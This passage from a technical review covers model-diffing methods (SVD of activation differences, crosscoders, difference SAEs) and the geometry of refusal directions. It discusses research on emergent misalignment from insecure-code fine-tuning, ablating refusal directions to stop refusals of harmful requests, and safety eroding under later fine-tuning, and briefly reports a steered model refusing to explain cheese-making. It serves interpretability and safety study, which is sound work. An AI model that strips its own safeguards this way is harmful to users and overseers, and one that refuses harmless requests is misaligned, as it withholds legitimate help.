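A learned signal can also lie outside the largest components. *Fresh in memory* (2025) studied models fine-tuned on two datasets in sequence. A linear classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a test item belonged to, but the two groups overlapped completely on a plot of the first two principal components. The first ten components together accounted for less than 30% of the variance. This analysis used the fine-tuned model's activations, not differences between models, but the same could happen with differences if other changes were larger.

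### Insecure code and toxic text

These problems affect how much one can conclude from an SVD in the debate over emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated requests. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that such training erodes earlier safety training, and that safe behaviour in different domains relies on shared directions.

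Giordani compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with its instruction-tuned version to look for a direction shared by insecure code and harmful replies. For each example of insecure code, Giordani subtracted the base model's final-layer activation from the instruction-tuned model's, then applied SVD to the differences. A second SVD used harmful replies to harmful requests. The second component for insecure code was highly similar to the first component for harmful replies. Giordani takes this as evidence that one internal direction suppresses both insecure code and harmful replies.

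The design passes some of the checks. As written, the formula gives both models the same input, which avoids the naive mismatch, although the paper doesn't describe the template. The final layer is also a relatively safe choice because extreme activations tend to appear only in intermediate layers, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026).

Giordani describes no centring step and no separate treatment of the mean, so the shared component may be a shift that instruction tuning produces on all text. Giordani argues against a trivial explanation of this kind by noting that the component ranks first for one dataset and second for the other. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because a shift's rank depends on what else varies in the data, and something specific to code could push a universal shift into second place.

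The evidence includes neither an ablation of the component nor a comparison with chance. A chance level based on random directions would be easy to beat anyway, because in this model's 5,120 dimensions the best match among 25 random pairs would rarely have a cosine above 0.05. A more useful baseline would be the same SVD on two unrelated harmless datasets, since these might share a component just as strongly.

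Giordani's other results suggest that instruction tuning might have a general effect on the model's activations. Giordani projected activations onto the mean difference between the instruction-tuned and base models, and the projections followed similar patterns on harmful and harmless datasets. The instruction-tuned model's predictions also had 13% to 49% lower entropy (less uncertainty about the next token) than the base model's on all nine datasets. A general change like this would alter the final-layer activations on almost any text.

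In an appendix, Giordani repeated the comparison with replies that refuse the same harmful requests, and the direction that had matched most closely now pointed the opposite way. Giordani interprets this as a direction that separates harmful replies from refusals. The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. The paper describes no rule for fixing the signs, and without one a cosine of −0.9 means the same as one of 0.9. The result is then only that the same axis appears for harmful replies and for refusals. That counts somewhat against Giordani's reading, because the two datasets share their user requests, and the component may reflect those requests or a general effect of instruction tuning.

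The SVD also leaves out the model trained on insecure code, so it can't show what that training changed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined narrow training directly. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice and computed activation differences on the training prompts. They then used the mean and top components of those differences to approximate the differences on separate evaluation prompts. With 128 components, the approximations at the last prompt token had cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the actual differences.

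Zhang and colleagues handle the mean explicitly, but they add it back before measuring the cosine, so a shared shift may account for much of the agreement. Their steering test also suggests a shared shift, because adding the mean difference from the training prompts generally moved evaluation activations closer to their fine-tuned values at layer 32 of 64, with exceptions at the last layer. At layer 32, the overlap between an evaluation prompt and the training prompts before fine-tuning explained 84% of the variation in how well the reconstruction worked, while overlap with random vectors, used as a control, explained 3%.

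This is good evidence that narrow training affects a model's processing of related prompts in similar ways, but it isn't evidence that the common change represents misalignment, because harmless training on code or finance might cause the same change. Zhang and colleagues plan to add benign prompts.

### Waves from data without waves

Principal components can also show patterns that the data don't contain. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) reviews work on phantom oscillations, wave-shaped components that appear even when the data contain no waves. Noise, smooth change along a continuum such as time, or small shifts between observations can produce them.

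This is not a concern for an SVD over separate prompts, which have no natural order. It could matter for studies that follow a model through many training checkpoints, or through successive token positions. Suppose a model's activations drift at random during fine-tuning, with each checkpoint a small random step from the last. For a long random walk in many dimensions, the $k$-th component of a centred PCA accounts for a share of

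$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the variation. The first component therefore accounts for about 61%, and the checkpoints' positions along it follow half a cosine wave, moving steadily from one end to the other. It would be easy to mistake this for a concept that the model gradually learned. Later components complete more waves. Simulating a random walk with the same number of checkpoints and similar step sizes would show how large a component to expect by chance.

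### Controls for a convincing study

To show that the largest component represents a learned concept, a study would need to rule out the other explanations separately:

1. **Formatting.** Run both models on identical tokens in the chat template and in a plain format that the base model can follow, such as "Question:" and "Answer:". A component that reflects the concept should appear in both.
2. **A shared shift.** Report the mean difference separately, and measure it on harmful, harmless and unrelated text. If a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts is the goal, report the base model's contrast too, and use different prompts to estimate the direction and to test it.
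3. **Extreme tokens.** Repeat the analysis without the first token and other special tokens, and report how much of the total squared length comes from the longest 1% of the differences.
4. **Training in general.** Fine-tune a second copy on harmless data of the same size and format. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) shows why this matters, using reward models, which score answers. In one based on Llama-3.1-8B, the length of the mean activation on harmful answers was 0.986 times the average length before fine-tuning. It rose to 0.9995 after fine-tuning on medical data, but a control fine-tune raised it almost as far, to 0.9989. The activations became more nearly parallel in both cases, so this change alone is not a sign of harmful training.
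5. **Causal effect.** Replace the component with the base model's value on the same input, which undoes the change without deleting whatever else lies along that direction. Compare the result with equally large changes along other directions, and measure fluency as well as the behaviour of interest. Testing several numbers of components would also catch cases like Llama's, where most of the effect lies well below the top.

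## Was the direction absent before fine-tuning?

A component can pass all of those controls and still represent a concept that the base model already had. Showing that fine-tuning created a direction therefore also requires evidence about the base model. An SVD of activation differences discards that evidence, but a crosscoder keeps it because its sparse dictionary covers both models. Researchers at first treated the crosscoder's output as a fairly direct list of what training had added.

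### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method as an extension of the SAE. Each crosscoder latent has two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{ft}}$, one for each model. But it has only one score per input, which the encoder computes from both models' activations:

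$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h_{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{ft}} \cdot h_{\text{ft}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the same scores:

$$\tilde h_{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h_{\text{ft}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + c^{\text{ft}}$$

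Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus an L1 penalty:

$$\|h_{\text{base}} - \tilde h_{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h_{\text{ft}} - \tilde h_{\text{ft}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|\big)$$

If a concept appears only in the fine-tuned model's activations, a base direction for it would add to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that direction to zero. Adding the two lengths separately makes such zeros more likely, because shortening the base direction lowers the penalty at the same rate however short it already is. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, shortening an already short base direction would barely lower it.

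Researchers then sort the latents by comparing the two lengths, for example with

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)} + 1\right)$$

This measure is 0 if only the base model has a direction, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 1 if only the fine-tuned model has one. When the fine-tuned model is a chat model, latents that score above 0.9 count as chat-only, although their base direction can still be up to a fifth as long as their chat direction. The early hypothesis was that chat training had introduced the concepts these latents represent.

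### Two ways to get a false zero

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways the L1 penalty can produce a zero for a concept that both models have.

In complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model, and the penalty removes its base direction altogether. Suppose that whenever a concept is active, it has strength 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, along the same direction. Let $\lambda = 2$ and fix the latent's score at 1. If the base direction has length $w$, the base model's share of the loss is

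$$(1 - w)^2 + 2w = 1 + w^2$$

which is lowest at $w = 0$. The same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 2. The latent looks chat-only, even though training only tripled the strength of an old concept.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. Suppose a concept has the same direction and strength 1 in both models. Of 12 inputs, 6 activate it in both models, 4 only in the chat model and 2 only in the base model. The most informative dictionary would have three latents, one for each of these groups. But two latents, one for each model, give the same reconstruction:

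| Dictionary | Sum of scores times lengths | Active latents, summed over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only latents | 6 × 2 + 4 + 2 = 18 | 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 |
| Chat-only and base-only latents | 10 + 8 = 18 | 10 + 8 = 18 |

Both dictionaries have the same L1 penalty, but the second leaves an entry free for something else. The result is a chat-only latent for a concept that the base model also represents on 6 of the same 10 inputs.

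### Latent scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each chat-only latent is still present in the base model. For a latent $j$, they find the multiple $\beta$ of its chat direction that best fits a set of target vectors $y_i$:

$$\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} - y_i\big\|^2$$

They fit $\beta$ separately to targets from the base model and the chat model, then divide the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it explains about as much there as in the chat model.

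The error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, detects shrinkage. Its targets are the parts of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct without latent $j$. In the shrinkage example, this part has length 1 in the base model and 3 in the chat model, so $\nu^\varepsilon$ is 1/3. The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, detects decoupling and uses the reconstructed activations as targets. In the decoupling example, the chat-only latent is active on 10 inputs, and on 6 of them other latents supply the same direction in the base reconstruction, so $\nu^r$ is 0.6.

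Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5. The second threshold is looser because even a latent that belongs only to the chat model overlaps a little with others. Both examples correctly fail this test.

### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

They trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. One used the L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize length. BatchTopK ranks latents by score times summed length, keeps an average of 100 per token across a batch and sets the rest to zero. Shrinking a base direction that helps with reconstruction therefore has no benefit. Because BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, it favors the three-latent dictionary in the decoupling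 example, which has 12 activations instead of 18.

| Latents | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed the latent-scaling test. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, and their error ratios reached about 0.5. Some were plainly decoupled, since 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine above 0.9. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, most chat-only latents passed the test.

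The two chat-only sets differ greatly in size, so Minder and colleagues also compared the 3,176 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$. At every threshold they tried, more of the BatchTopK latents counted as chat-specific. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. So the original method both listed too many concepts and missed some of the better candidates.

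BatchTopK probably still misses some chat-only latents because it favors shared ones. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model takes priority over a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one. To remove this bias, Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not increase.

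#### Patching the latents into the base model's activations

The researchers next tested whether the crosscoders capture differences that affect behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between the models, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the resulting next-token predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Adding the full reconstructed difference reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start, compared with using the unmodified base activation.

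Both crosscoders reduced the divergence by almost the same amount, although one had 24 times as many chat-only latents as the other. A dictionary can therefore capture the difference between two models well and still be wrong about which concepts are new. Both crosscoders also missed some changes that matter for behaviour. Over whole responses, patching in only the parts they failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than patching in the reconstruction did.

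BatchTopK did better in a narrower comparison, between the upper and lower halves of its 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$. Adding the upper half reduced the divergence on the early tokens by 50%, and adding the lower half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, adding the upper half reduced the divergence no more than adding the lower half.

#### The surviving latents

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents have a clear interpretation. One was strongly active on a request for bomb-making instructions and inactive on a hostile remark about French people, while another showed the reverse pattern. Steering the chat model with the first made it decline, at least initially, to explain how to make cheese. Other latents respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, requests to paraphrase, and jokes. Another seems to track whether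 the model lacks the information it needs, and was active on a question about the current price of gold but not on one about what determines that price.

A model pretrained on web text probably already represented jokes and false statements. Chat training may have added something more specific, such as keeping track of them at the point where the assistant's reply begins. The latents' activity supports this interpretation, since about 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. Copying the chat model's activations into the base model's run only at template tokens also reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

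Template tokens also make it harder to show that a direction was absent, because the base model may not represent a concept at these unfamiliar tokens even if it does at the end of a plain-text question. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* that Gemma's official template often breaks the base model, so they labelled the speakers in plain text instead. In their L1 crosscoder, 1.6% of latents counted as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder trained with the template. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary may both have contributed to the lower share.

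### An old concept on new inputs

Minder and colleagues describe a more basic limitation. Even with BatchTopK, their method cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that is now active on different inputs.

The decoupling example shows how a latent can look chat-specific even though the base model uses the same concept. In the three-latent dictionary, which BatchTopK favours, the chat-only latent is active on the 4 inputs where only the chat model uses the concept. The base model's activations contain nothing along the latent's direction on those inputs, so $\nu^\varepsilon$ and $\nu^r$ are both 0, and the latent passes as chat-specific. But the base model uses the same concept, along the same direction, on 8 other inputs. Because both models share the latent's score, a base direction of zero means only that the base model does not use the direction when this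 latent is active.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues produced this result deliberately, using artificial activations for two models. The models had the same concepts but did not always activate them on the same inputs. When a concept was rarely active in both models at once, the crosscoder represented it as exclusive to one model, even though both models had it. The researchers also compared a base model with a fine-tuned version and found that the interpretable latents exclusive to each model were active in similar contexts, such as text about chatbot behaviour. If chat training had created the concept of a chatbot, the base model should not have had exclusive latents for it.

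The 109 decoupled pairs in Gemma also suggest reuse. In about 60% of them, the two latents were active mainly on different inputs, and in some pairs they were almost never active on the same input. Minder and colleagues conclude that the two models encode some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts. This is much like the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues describe.

There is also some evidence that the direction was absent before fine-tuning. If a chat-only latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder represented a concept the base model already had, we might expect the dictionary to contain another latent for that concept, which the base model also uses and which points in nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues found no such match with a cosine above 0.9. This counts against the simplest kind of reuse, but the old concept could be a mixture of several latents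 or be missing from the dictionary.

### Do newer methods remove the limitation?

#### SAEs trained on activation differences

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary SAE on the chat activation minus the base activation, as Prasanth K did for LoRA adapters. Dumas, Minder and Nanda tried this on Gemma 2 2B in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) and repeated the patching test. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the residual stream, closed 82%.

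In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) used a similar SAE to explain particular differences between the same two models. They picked tokens where the models' predictions diverged and estimated which latent contributed most to the difference. One such latent seemed to suppress the phrase "or concerns". They built a hybrid from the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones, and it continued an offer of help with that phrase in 42% of samples. Steering the hybrid with the latent reduced this to 2%. Other latents controlled role-play and expressions of uncertainty.

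Difference SAEs seem better than crosscoders for finding what changed, but they provide even less evidence that a direction was absent before fine-tuning because, like an SVD, they take only the difference between the models as input. In one of Aranguri and colleagues' examples, steering the base model with a latent halved the gap between the two models' predictions at one token, so the base model's later layers could already respond to that latent's direction.

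#### Dedicated-feature crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model. A latent in one model's part cannot contribute to the other model's reconstruction, so its direction in the other model is zero by construction, which is not evidence that the concept was absent there. In a test on artificial data with 102 exclusive concepts, this design recovered more of them than standard crosscoders did, but it usually produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts that the crosscoder had assigned to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a concept is worse than flagging too many. It makes the design less suitable for proving that a concept is new, since a concept assigned to one model may exist in both.

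They also developed a test that does not rely on the dictionary. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, translate a latent's direction through it, steer both models, and have a language model compare the effects. A latent is exclusive if it has no similar effect in the second model. They applied the test to Llama and Qwen models with different architectures. A base model and its fine-tuned version already share coordinates, so one could skip the map and add the same vector to both.

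#### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, did steer both models in this way. They studied narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are so small that a standard crosscoder spends nearly all its latents on what the models share. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for changes and added a loss term for predicting the activation difference from those latents alone:

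$$\big\|(h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

Here $z_\Delta$ holds the scores of the reserved latents, and the columns of $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are their directions in the fine-tuned and base models. Part of the training data consisted of prompts with replies generated by one of the two models, and both models then processed this text.

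The ten test models had the same kinds of narrow training as those in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, such as false facts and a preference for cats. For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three reserved latents that were weighted most toward the fine-tuned model and checked whether steering with them affected the trained behaviour. They found a relevant latent in all 10 models, compared with 6 using a crosscoder with designated shared latents and 4 or 5 using BatchTopK crosscoders (their paper gives both counts).

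Steering with most of the recovered latents also worked in the models before the narrow training. One such model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed with the claim when steered. Kassem and colleagues interpret such results as evidence of capabilities that were present but inactive. At the very least, a latent can be associated much more strongly with the fine-tuned model and still point along a direction that affects the base model's later layers.

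The steering result is weaker evidence that the base model ever used these directions itself. A vector taken from a model fine-tuned on the false claim may already encode that claim, and the base model's later layers may only be translating it into output. The cat model suggests that a direction can also be partly present before fine-tuning. Steering its base version produced affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants, but no particular preference for cats. The general part of that direction probably existed before fine-tuning, while the preference for cats seems to have needed the new weights.

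Kassem and colleagues also ran a null test by training the Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of one model. No latent was noticeably more strongly associated with one copy than the other. This rules out only the crudest kind of false positive, because the activation differences were all zero. A harder test would use two models that both have a concept but use it in different situations, as in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' artificial data.

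None of these methods removes the limitation using the dictionary alone, so the useful evidence about the base model comes from experiments on that model.

### Evidence that would show absence

The first test is whether the base model's activations represent the concept, which also tests for reuse. A classifier can detect the concept along any direction, but it must also work on a different kind of text, so that it can't rely on vocabulary alone. Projecting the activations onto the direction being studied tests that direction specifically. Both methods need to be run on plain text as well as the chat template, and at neighbouring layers as well as the one where the latent was found.

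The second test is steering in both models, with other vectors of the same length as controls. The two tests can disagree, and the disagreement is informative:

| Base activations track the concept along the direction | Steering the base model produces the behaviour | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An old concept that new inputs now activate |
| Yes | No | An old concept that later layers now use differently |
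| No | Yes | Later layers could already respond, but the base model rarely or never activated the direction |
| No | No | The best candidate for a new direction |

The backtracking vector that Ward and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B belongs in the second row. Some of Kassem and colleagues' latents may belong in the third row, but the researchers did not report how the base model's activations varied along those directions.

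Comparisons also need to control for dictionary size. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' artificial data, a dictionary with far more latents than there were concepts represented shared and exclusive concepts about equally cleanly. When the dictionary had about as many latents as there were concepts, exclusive latents were active much more often than shared ones, apparently because an exclusive latent was worth including only if it covered several concepts. In the real models they studied, exclusive latents were also more active, by a factor of about ten. A chat-only latent from a small dictionary may therefore combine a new concept with several old ones. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from about 18,000 latents to 114,000, one or two dominant latents became about six related ones. Retraining the dictionary with several sizes and random seeds would show which latents consistently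 appear as chat-only.

Finally, a concept may seem absent because the test data contain few examples of it. Minder and colleagues computed their ratios on 50 million tokens. If a direction is never active in a random sample of that size, and the tokens are roughly independent, its true rate is probably below 3 in 50 million. A pretraining corpus of a trillion tokens could still contain 60,000 cases, which may be enough for a model to learn the concept. Running the base model on more random web text would be an inefficient way to find such cases. For a refusal latent, better test data would be letters, interviews and customer-service exchanges in which people decline to help.

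## How many directions change, and are they stable? Evidence from refusal

Even if fine-tuning creates a direction for a concept, that direction may be only one of several, and later training may move it or stop the model from using it. Refusal is the best concept for studying this because researchers have estimated its directions in many models, with several methods, and before and after further training. They report anywhere from one direction to many, largely because they count different things.

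### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They studied chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They looked for directions where adding more of the direction makes refusal steadily more likely, and removing it stops refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones.

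The optimised directions had fewer side effects than difference-of-means directions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, removing an optimised direction reduced accuracy by about 40% less on average than removing a difference-of-means direction. So the difference-of-means direction probably contains some things unrelated to refusal.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Take $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_i$ of length 1. The cone they span is every mixture with no negative weights:

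$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. It excludes negative weights because the reverse of a refusal direction would work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the vectors so that mixtures sampled from the cone had both properties, and found cones with several dimensions. According to TUM's project page, *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, cones in the smaller Qwen2.5 models lost their effect faster as dimensions were added, so larger models seem to have higher-dimensional cones.

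A model can have a two-dimensional refusal cone but only one refusal signal. Suppose later layers use only the first of three coordinates, and the model refuses if it is above 1. Harmful requests give $(2,4,4)$ and harmless ones $(0,4,4)$, where the fours come from the large mean that all activations share. Removing the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ lowers the first coordinate on harmful requests from 2 to −0.64. Removing the perpendicular direction $(0.4, -0.3, 0.87)$ lowers it to about 0.77. Either removal stops the refusal, and adding either direction encourages it. The same holds for every mixture of the two, so together they form a two-dimensional cone.

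#### Independence beyond orthogonality

Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. Removing $u$ from the activation at layer 10 leaves the projection onto a perpendicular $v$ unchanged at that layer, but can still change it at layer 11 if that layer uses $u$ to compute what it writes along $v$. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore use a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it only if intervening on either leaves the other unaffected, including through nonlinear effects in later layers. They find several refusal directions that meet this criterion and conclude that distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

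The criterion rules out one direction working by changing the other, but both could still act on a third signal, as in the example with three coordinates. A shared signal would also explain why steering along the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, described earlier, had such similar effects. These experiments used finished chat models, so they don't show how many of the directions came from safety training.

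### Refusal wording and stable rank

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets asks why refusal should be so low-dimensional at all, and looks for the answer in the training text. Labunets measures dimension by stable rank:

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

This is 1 divided by the largest component's share of the uncentred variation. It equals 1 if all the rows of $M$ are parallel, and 2 if the largest component accounts for half the variation. Unlike effective rank, it needs no threshold, but it doesn't measure how the rest of the variation is spread.

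The argument concerns the first token of the refusal:

1. Training raises the probability of the target token $r$. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is
$$g = \sum_t p_t w_t - w_r$$
where $w_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$ and $p_t$ is the probability the model gives it.
2. Gradient descent favours a change in the opposite direction, toward $w_r$ and away from the average of the tokens the model currently expects.
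3. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pushes toward the same $w_r$. If the model's predictions are also similar across prompts, the pushes are nearly parallel, and their stable rank is close to 1.
4. If refusals begin in many ways, the pushes point toward different token vectors, and the stable rank rises.

For the targets alone, the relationship is exact. Let $E$ have one row per example, with a 1 in the column for that example's first token and zeros elsewhere. The squared singular values of $E$ are the number of times each token occurs, so

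$$\text{sr}(E) = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. If 80 refusals all begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If they are split evenly among 16 openings, it is 16. The stable rank of the gradients can be much lower, because the prediction term doesn't depend on the target and unembedding vectors can overlap.

The refusal direction works best in the middle layers, so the variety also has to persist through the backward pass from later layers. Labunets proves that it would if every example passed through the same well-behaved linear map. Real layers respond differently to each prompt, so Labunets also measured the variety in OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, an open model with 16 layers. With the same 80 harmful prompts and between 1 and 16 refusal openings, the stable rank of the gradients generally rose with the number of openings. It was 1.9 to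 2.5 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15.

#### From gradients to the refusal direction

Labunets next compared these pushes with the model's existing refusal geometry. For each harmful prompt, Labunets took the activation where the reply begins and subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts. Across sets of 60 prompts, these differences had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, as did the activation changes from one small training step toward a refusal. At layer 7, the main axis of those changes had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

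Neither result shows how the direction first formed. The mean of the residuals is the refusal direction, so a low stable rank mostly shows that this mean is large compared with the variation between prompts. The training steps also started from a model that already refuses, so they may have moved activations along a direction that already existed. Steps toward random English words moved activations along roughly the same axis in the opposite direction, which is expected if any other first word makes a refusal less likely.

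A fine-tuning experiment provides better evidence. Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common refusal openings, and compared the copies once each refused at least 60% of the time. With more openings, the residuals had a higher stable rank, especially in middle and late layers, and ablating the difference-of-means direction reduced refusals less. The wording is the most likely cause, since the questions and desired behaviour were the same for every copy, although the number of training steps differed.

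If so, refusal may look one-dimensional partly because so many replies in safety datasets begin with the same word, and not because the concept of refusal is simple. Similarly, a model with several refusal directions may have learned several ways to begin a refusal.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed weight gradients for refusals and for correct answers to science questions. The largest components accounted for 49% of the measured variation for refusals and 27% for the science answers. Guo, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that safety depends on few directions, but by Labunets's argument, the same gap would appear if the refusals were worded more uniformly than the science answers.

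The evidence for Labunets's explanation comes from one small model, and the derivation covers only supervised training on the first token. Preference training and reinforcement learning have different objectives, and training on later tokens could add other directions.

### Is there a subspace specific to safety?

Some methods for keeping a model safe during fine-tuning assume that safety has its own subspace, which training can avoid changing. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

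They first applied SVD to the difference in weights between each base model and its aligned version, and took the top singular vectors as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems, on harmful question-and-answer pairs, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data. If the subspace were specific to safety, weight updates from harmful data should lie in it more than updates from useful data do.

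The alignment directions did not separate useful updates from harmful ones. The share of an update's squared size inside the subspace grew in proportion to the subspace's dimension, at the same rate for useful updates, harmful updates and random subspaces. The top directions affected behaviour more than random ones, but they affected both usefulness and harmfulness. In Qwen-2.5 3B, training on the mixture raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and average harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the update in the top half of the alignment directions gave 65% accuracy and 1.69 harmfulness, compared with 64% and 1.57 for a random half. When Ponkshe and colleagues instead removed the part inside the subspace, usefulness and harmfulness fell together.

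They also compared the main subspaces of different updates directly. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces of dimensions $k_V$ and $k_W$, the overlap is

$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, the expected value is $\max(k_V,k_W)/d$. All pairs of updates overlapped more than this. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most, more than the alignment and harmful updates did, even though alignment and harmful training both act on safety, in opposite directions.

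#### Overlapping activations can still be separable

Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations from three sets of 5,000 prompts, one mathematical and two harmful. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics set. The researchers conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models.

That conclusion is too strong, because this test can't detect a difference of means. Suppose every harmful prompt gives the activation $(5,1)$ and every harmless prompt gives $(5,-1)$. The main directions of the two sets have an overlap of 0.85, yet the sign of the second coordinate separates the sets perfectly. Refusal directions are also differences of means, and they can be small compared with the component that all the activations share.

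The results are therefore compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues, because a direction can control refusal in one checkpoint without belonging to a subspace that contains all safety-related changes and nothing else. Ponkshe and colleagues provide good evidence against such a subspace among the largest directions of the weight updates. Their tests do not show whether a single direction controls refusal, or whether it would still do so after more training.

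### Drift under later training

The refusal direction appears to change most when a base model first becomes a chat model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found a gap between base and post-trained refusal directions, which was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo, Labunets found that ablating the base model's direction had almost no effect, whereas the supervised checkpoint had a working direction. The directions after later preference training and reinforcement learning stayed closely aligned with the supervised checkpoint's direction.

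Fine-tuning on data unrelated to refusal seems to preserve the refusal direction less well. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, trained three chat models on about 6,700 reasoning examples and 10,000 ordinary conversations, none of them meant to weaken safety. They recomputed the refusal direction during training and measured its cosine with the original. The direction drifted steadily in all three models and changed most sharply in the first of ten passes over the data. The drift was strong in the deeper layers.

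To test whether drift contributes to the loss of safety, they added a penalty for changing the projections of the training texts onto the original direction $\mathbf{r}_\ell$:

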